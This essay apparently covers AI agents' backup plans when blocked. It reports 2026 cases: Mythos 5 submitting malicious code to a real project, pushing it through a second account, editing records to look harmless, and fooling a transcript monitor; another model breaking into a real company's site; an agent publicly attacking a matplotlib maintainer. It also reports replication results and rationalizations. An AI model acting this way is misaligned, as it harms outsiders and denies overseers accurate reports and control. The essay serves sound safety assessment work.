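The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that a system with enough general intelligence to threaten humanity could also reflect on its goals and would try to make them ethically coherent. Bales and colleagues reply that many intelligent people in history endangered large numbers of others without reconsidering what they wanted.

Training can also produce tendencies that nobody intended. Bales and colleagues describe a system, rewarded with points in a boat-racing game, that learned to steer in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. Another system learned to pick up shields in a game where monsters made them useful, and kept doing so in places that had no monsters. A backup habit like this wastes effort but does no harm, so even a badly learned tendency to prepare is not in itself a sign of danger.

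Most backup plans are harmless or helpful. The assistant could plan to ask the client whether she would take a scan, to tell the manager at 3:15 that the courier hasn't come, or to leave the envelope at the desk and report that it had not delivered the contract. Each of these is a contingency plan if the assistant decides on it before three. An agent with such plans is more reliable, and may be safer, because it has something acceptable to do when it gets stuck. Removing its ability to plan could make it worse, for instance by leading it to repeat a payment that had already gone through.

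A harmless backup plan helps only if the agent prefers it to harmful ones. Suppose a developer trains an assistant to get a contract delivered, giving it 100 points for a delivery and none for honestly reporting failure. If the courier doesn't come, the assistant could misuse a colleague's account to pay for a taxi. The taxi has a 60% chance of delivering the contract, so it is worth 60 points on average. The developer would have to deduct more than 60 points for misusing the account to make an honest report the better choice. If an honest report earned 50 points, a deduction of just over 10 would be enough.

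Trained models don't necessarily calculate like this, but the example shows why rewarding only finished work is risky. Under that reward, reporting failure is the agent's worst option, even if the agent fully understands that it can report.

Another reply is that companies have commercial reasons to prevent disasters, and they control what they build. Bales and colleagues find this reasonable in principle but doubt that prevention will be easy in practice, because developers may not foresee the misbehaviour before release. Misbehaviour that appears only after a failure would be particularly easy to miss if developers mostly tested the agent on tasks that went smoothly.

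### What happened when agents got stuck

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well AI agents could break into simulated company networks. The agents had access to the real internet, and the developers' safeguards against hacking were off. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of them, an agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. The investigators counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected.

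In the most serious run, Mythos 5 clearly tried a second route after its first one failed. *Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the model at first followed AISI's rules on permitted methods. When its attempts to get into the simulated network failed, it submitted malicious code to a real public software project, expecting one of the network's servers to download it. The project's maintainer rejected the code. Mythos 5 then submitted a rewritten version and used another account to argue for accepting it. It was still pressuring the maintainers when it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

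UK AISI found no resulting harm. But when someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. AISI attributes the deception to the agent's pursuit of its assigned task, so the agent used harmful means, but there is no evidence that it had a separate harmful goal.

It is less clear that Mythos 5 had a backup plan in the strict sense. AISI's account of an agent that "kept searching for a way through" describes replanning. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model called one of its attempts a "fallback" in later experiments based on the same incident. But the model had already started that attempt, much as the assistant might book two couriers for the same hour instead of keeping one in reserve.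 In a separate simulated task, Mythos 5 wrote that one idea would not work unless a particular event occurred. That is closer to a contingency plan, because it includes a condition for using the idea.

One agent also left accounts and instructions online, and agents in later runs found and used them. An agent can therefore have a route that it did nothing to prepare. An assessor who examined only the later runs might overestimate how much those agents had worked out for themselves.

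Faults in the tests made misconduct more likely. Some runs had faulty instructions that led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could not solve the task by permitted means. AISI also hadn't specifically told the agents not to manipulate people or use the internet against outsiders, because it wasn't clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. These faults don't fully explain the misconduct, since it sometimes occurred even when the agent had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly. An agent that believed it was stuck could also have stopped and reported that.

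Anthropic disclosed similar incidents in its own tests that July. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 had to attack a fictional company. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that when the model couldn't reach it, the model found a real company with the same name and broke into its website. In another, Mythos 5 needed an email address to open an account, but needed a phone number to get one. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the model tried and failed to obtain money for a number, then found a free email provider. In both cases, the model took a second route after a failure, but neither account mentions a plan made in advance.

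These two incidents are weaker evidence of a willingness to harm people. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the instructions described the setting as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet.

A similar incident occurred outside testing. Anthropic (2026) describes an autonomous agent that submitted code to the maintainers of matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. When a maintainer rejected the code, as happens to human programmers every day, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind.

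Severe cases seem to be rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly of tests and training, and found four incidents of this severity, all in cybersecurity tests by the same partner. But its first-stage scan for signs of internet access picked out only 9.2 million of those transcripts, and many of the agents in that smaller group probably finished their tasks without difficulty. The search therefore doesn't measure how often an agent misbehaves when it is blocked and has a harmful route available.

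### What agents do and what they say when asked

To study that, Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the July incident in a simulation. Long tasks produce more text than a model can take in at once, so the surrounding software periodically replaces older text with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it questions about the situation.

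With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. Yet with all 16 additions, it went on with the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section prohibiting the attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs, so the explicit prohibition evidently had a large effect even though the facts that justified it had almost none.

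All the models in the main comparison except Claude Opus 5.5 often continued an attack in situations where, if asked, they said it would harm real people. This result for the other six models depends partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three of the six showed little or no mismatch between their answers and their actions.

An interview can therefore show an assessor whether an agent recognizes a harmful route, but not whether the agent would take it. The office manager might ask her assistant if it would ever use a colleague's account and get a sincere no. She would learn more by watching what it does when the courier hasn't come by 3:15.

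Mythos 5 often justified its attack by claiming that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for this conclusion. One was that every other way into the network looked blocked, so the test's designers must have intended the model to attack. As an agent that reasons like this runs out of harmless routes, it becomes more confident that a harmful one is allowed.

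The researchers suspect that training has favoured models whose reasoning reaches whatever conclusion lets them finish the task, though they acknowledge that their evidence is indirect. Anthropic's researchers, whom Deutscher quotes, propose that the model has a kind of "momentum": its notes and earlier actions imply that someone has already approved its current course. Both explanations could be true. Researchers could test the momentum account by giving a model the same facts without any record of having started the attack, which should make it more willing to stop.

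Bad justifications also make an agent harder to supervise. Anthropic uses a separate program to check transcripts for misconduct, but that program would probably have missed one of the company's own incidents because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate. Someone who found a backup plan in an agent's written reasoning could likewise accept the agent's explanation of why the plan was harmless.

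Järviniemi and colleagues also ran 100 different simulated hacking tasks. Each began with a summary of failed attempts, so the models were already looking for another approach. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason it gave when it did not.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
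| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but an assessor should be more worried about GPT-5.5 because it might attack if the obstacles were easier to overcome, or if a more capable version could overcome them. Opus 5.5's stated reason for not attacking would still apply in either case.

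The newer Claude models were also more likely to suspect that someone was testing their conduct. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs, so it probably wasn't adjusting its behavior for the researchers. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models improved because of better training or because they recognized the test. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% may not be a good estimate of what it would do on the real internet.

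A model that abandons a plan may still cause harm if it doesn't undo the steps it has already taken. In the recreated incident, models that gave up the attack usually didn't undo what they had already done to the maintainer's project. Similarly, an assistant that decides at 3:30 not to use a colleague's account after all should also cancel the taxi it has ordered.

### How assessors treat planning ability

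Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assesses Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including by respecting limits. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview to be its best-aligned release so far, but found that it could still take worrying actions to get around obstacles and was better than earlier models at working around restrictions. The assessment considers evidence of the model's behavior as well as abilities such as keeping secrets and acting carefully and decisively.

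A model that tries harmful workarounds less often can still do more harm if more of its attempts succeed. If one model tries a harmful workaround in 4% of the tasks where it gets stuck and succeeds in 10% of those attempts, it does harm in 0.4% of such tasks. A newer model that tries one in only 1% of such tasks but succeeds in 80% of its attempts does harm in 0.8% of them.

UK AISI concluded from the July incident that people who design tests should assume a capable model may try to exceed its task, and should limit in advance what it could do rather than rely on it to stay within bounds. Under this approach, planning ability is a reason for precautions but not proof of bad intentions. The approach makes sense when the fourth step of the argument is uncertain, because limiting what an agent can do protects people whether or not the agent would have misbehaved.

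To reduce that uncertainty, an assessor has to block the agent's plan and see what it does. In the office example, the assessor could keep the courier from coming while leaving a simulated colleague's account within reach and the manager available to answer messages. The account should be easy to use in some runs and difficult in others. If the assistant leaves the account alone only when it is difficult to use, its good conduct may not last as it becomes more capable. To be 95% confident that the rate of misuse is below 1%, the assessor would need about 300 runs with no misuse, and would still have to consider whether the assistant had recognized the test.

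The burdens a backup plan creates, and who bears them, matter more than the route it takes. A second courier costs the firm some money, and an unexpected scan may annoy the client. Using a colleague's account burdens someone who never agreed to it, and an agent that ignores such burdens will be drawn to many backups that a considerate person would rule out. The assessor should include the effort and expense of undoing whatever the agent leaves behind.

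The assessor should also check whether the agent tells anyone what it did. If the assistant uses the account and says so at 3:20, the manager can apologize to her colleague, cancel the taxi and change the assistant's instructions. If it reports only that the contract is on its way, she has no reason to do any of this and will probably trust it with more deliveries. Its report may also be sincere but wrong, as Mythos 5's claims about simulated people may have been, so the assessor needs to compare the report with a record of what the assistant did.
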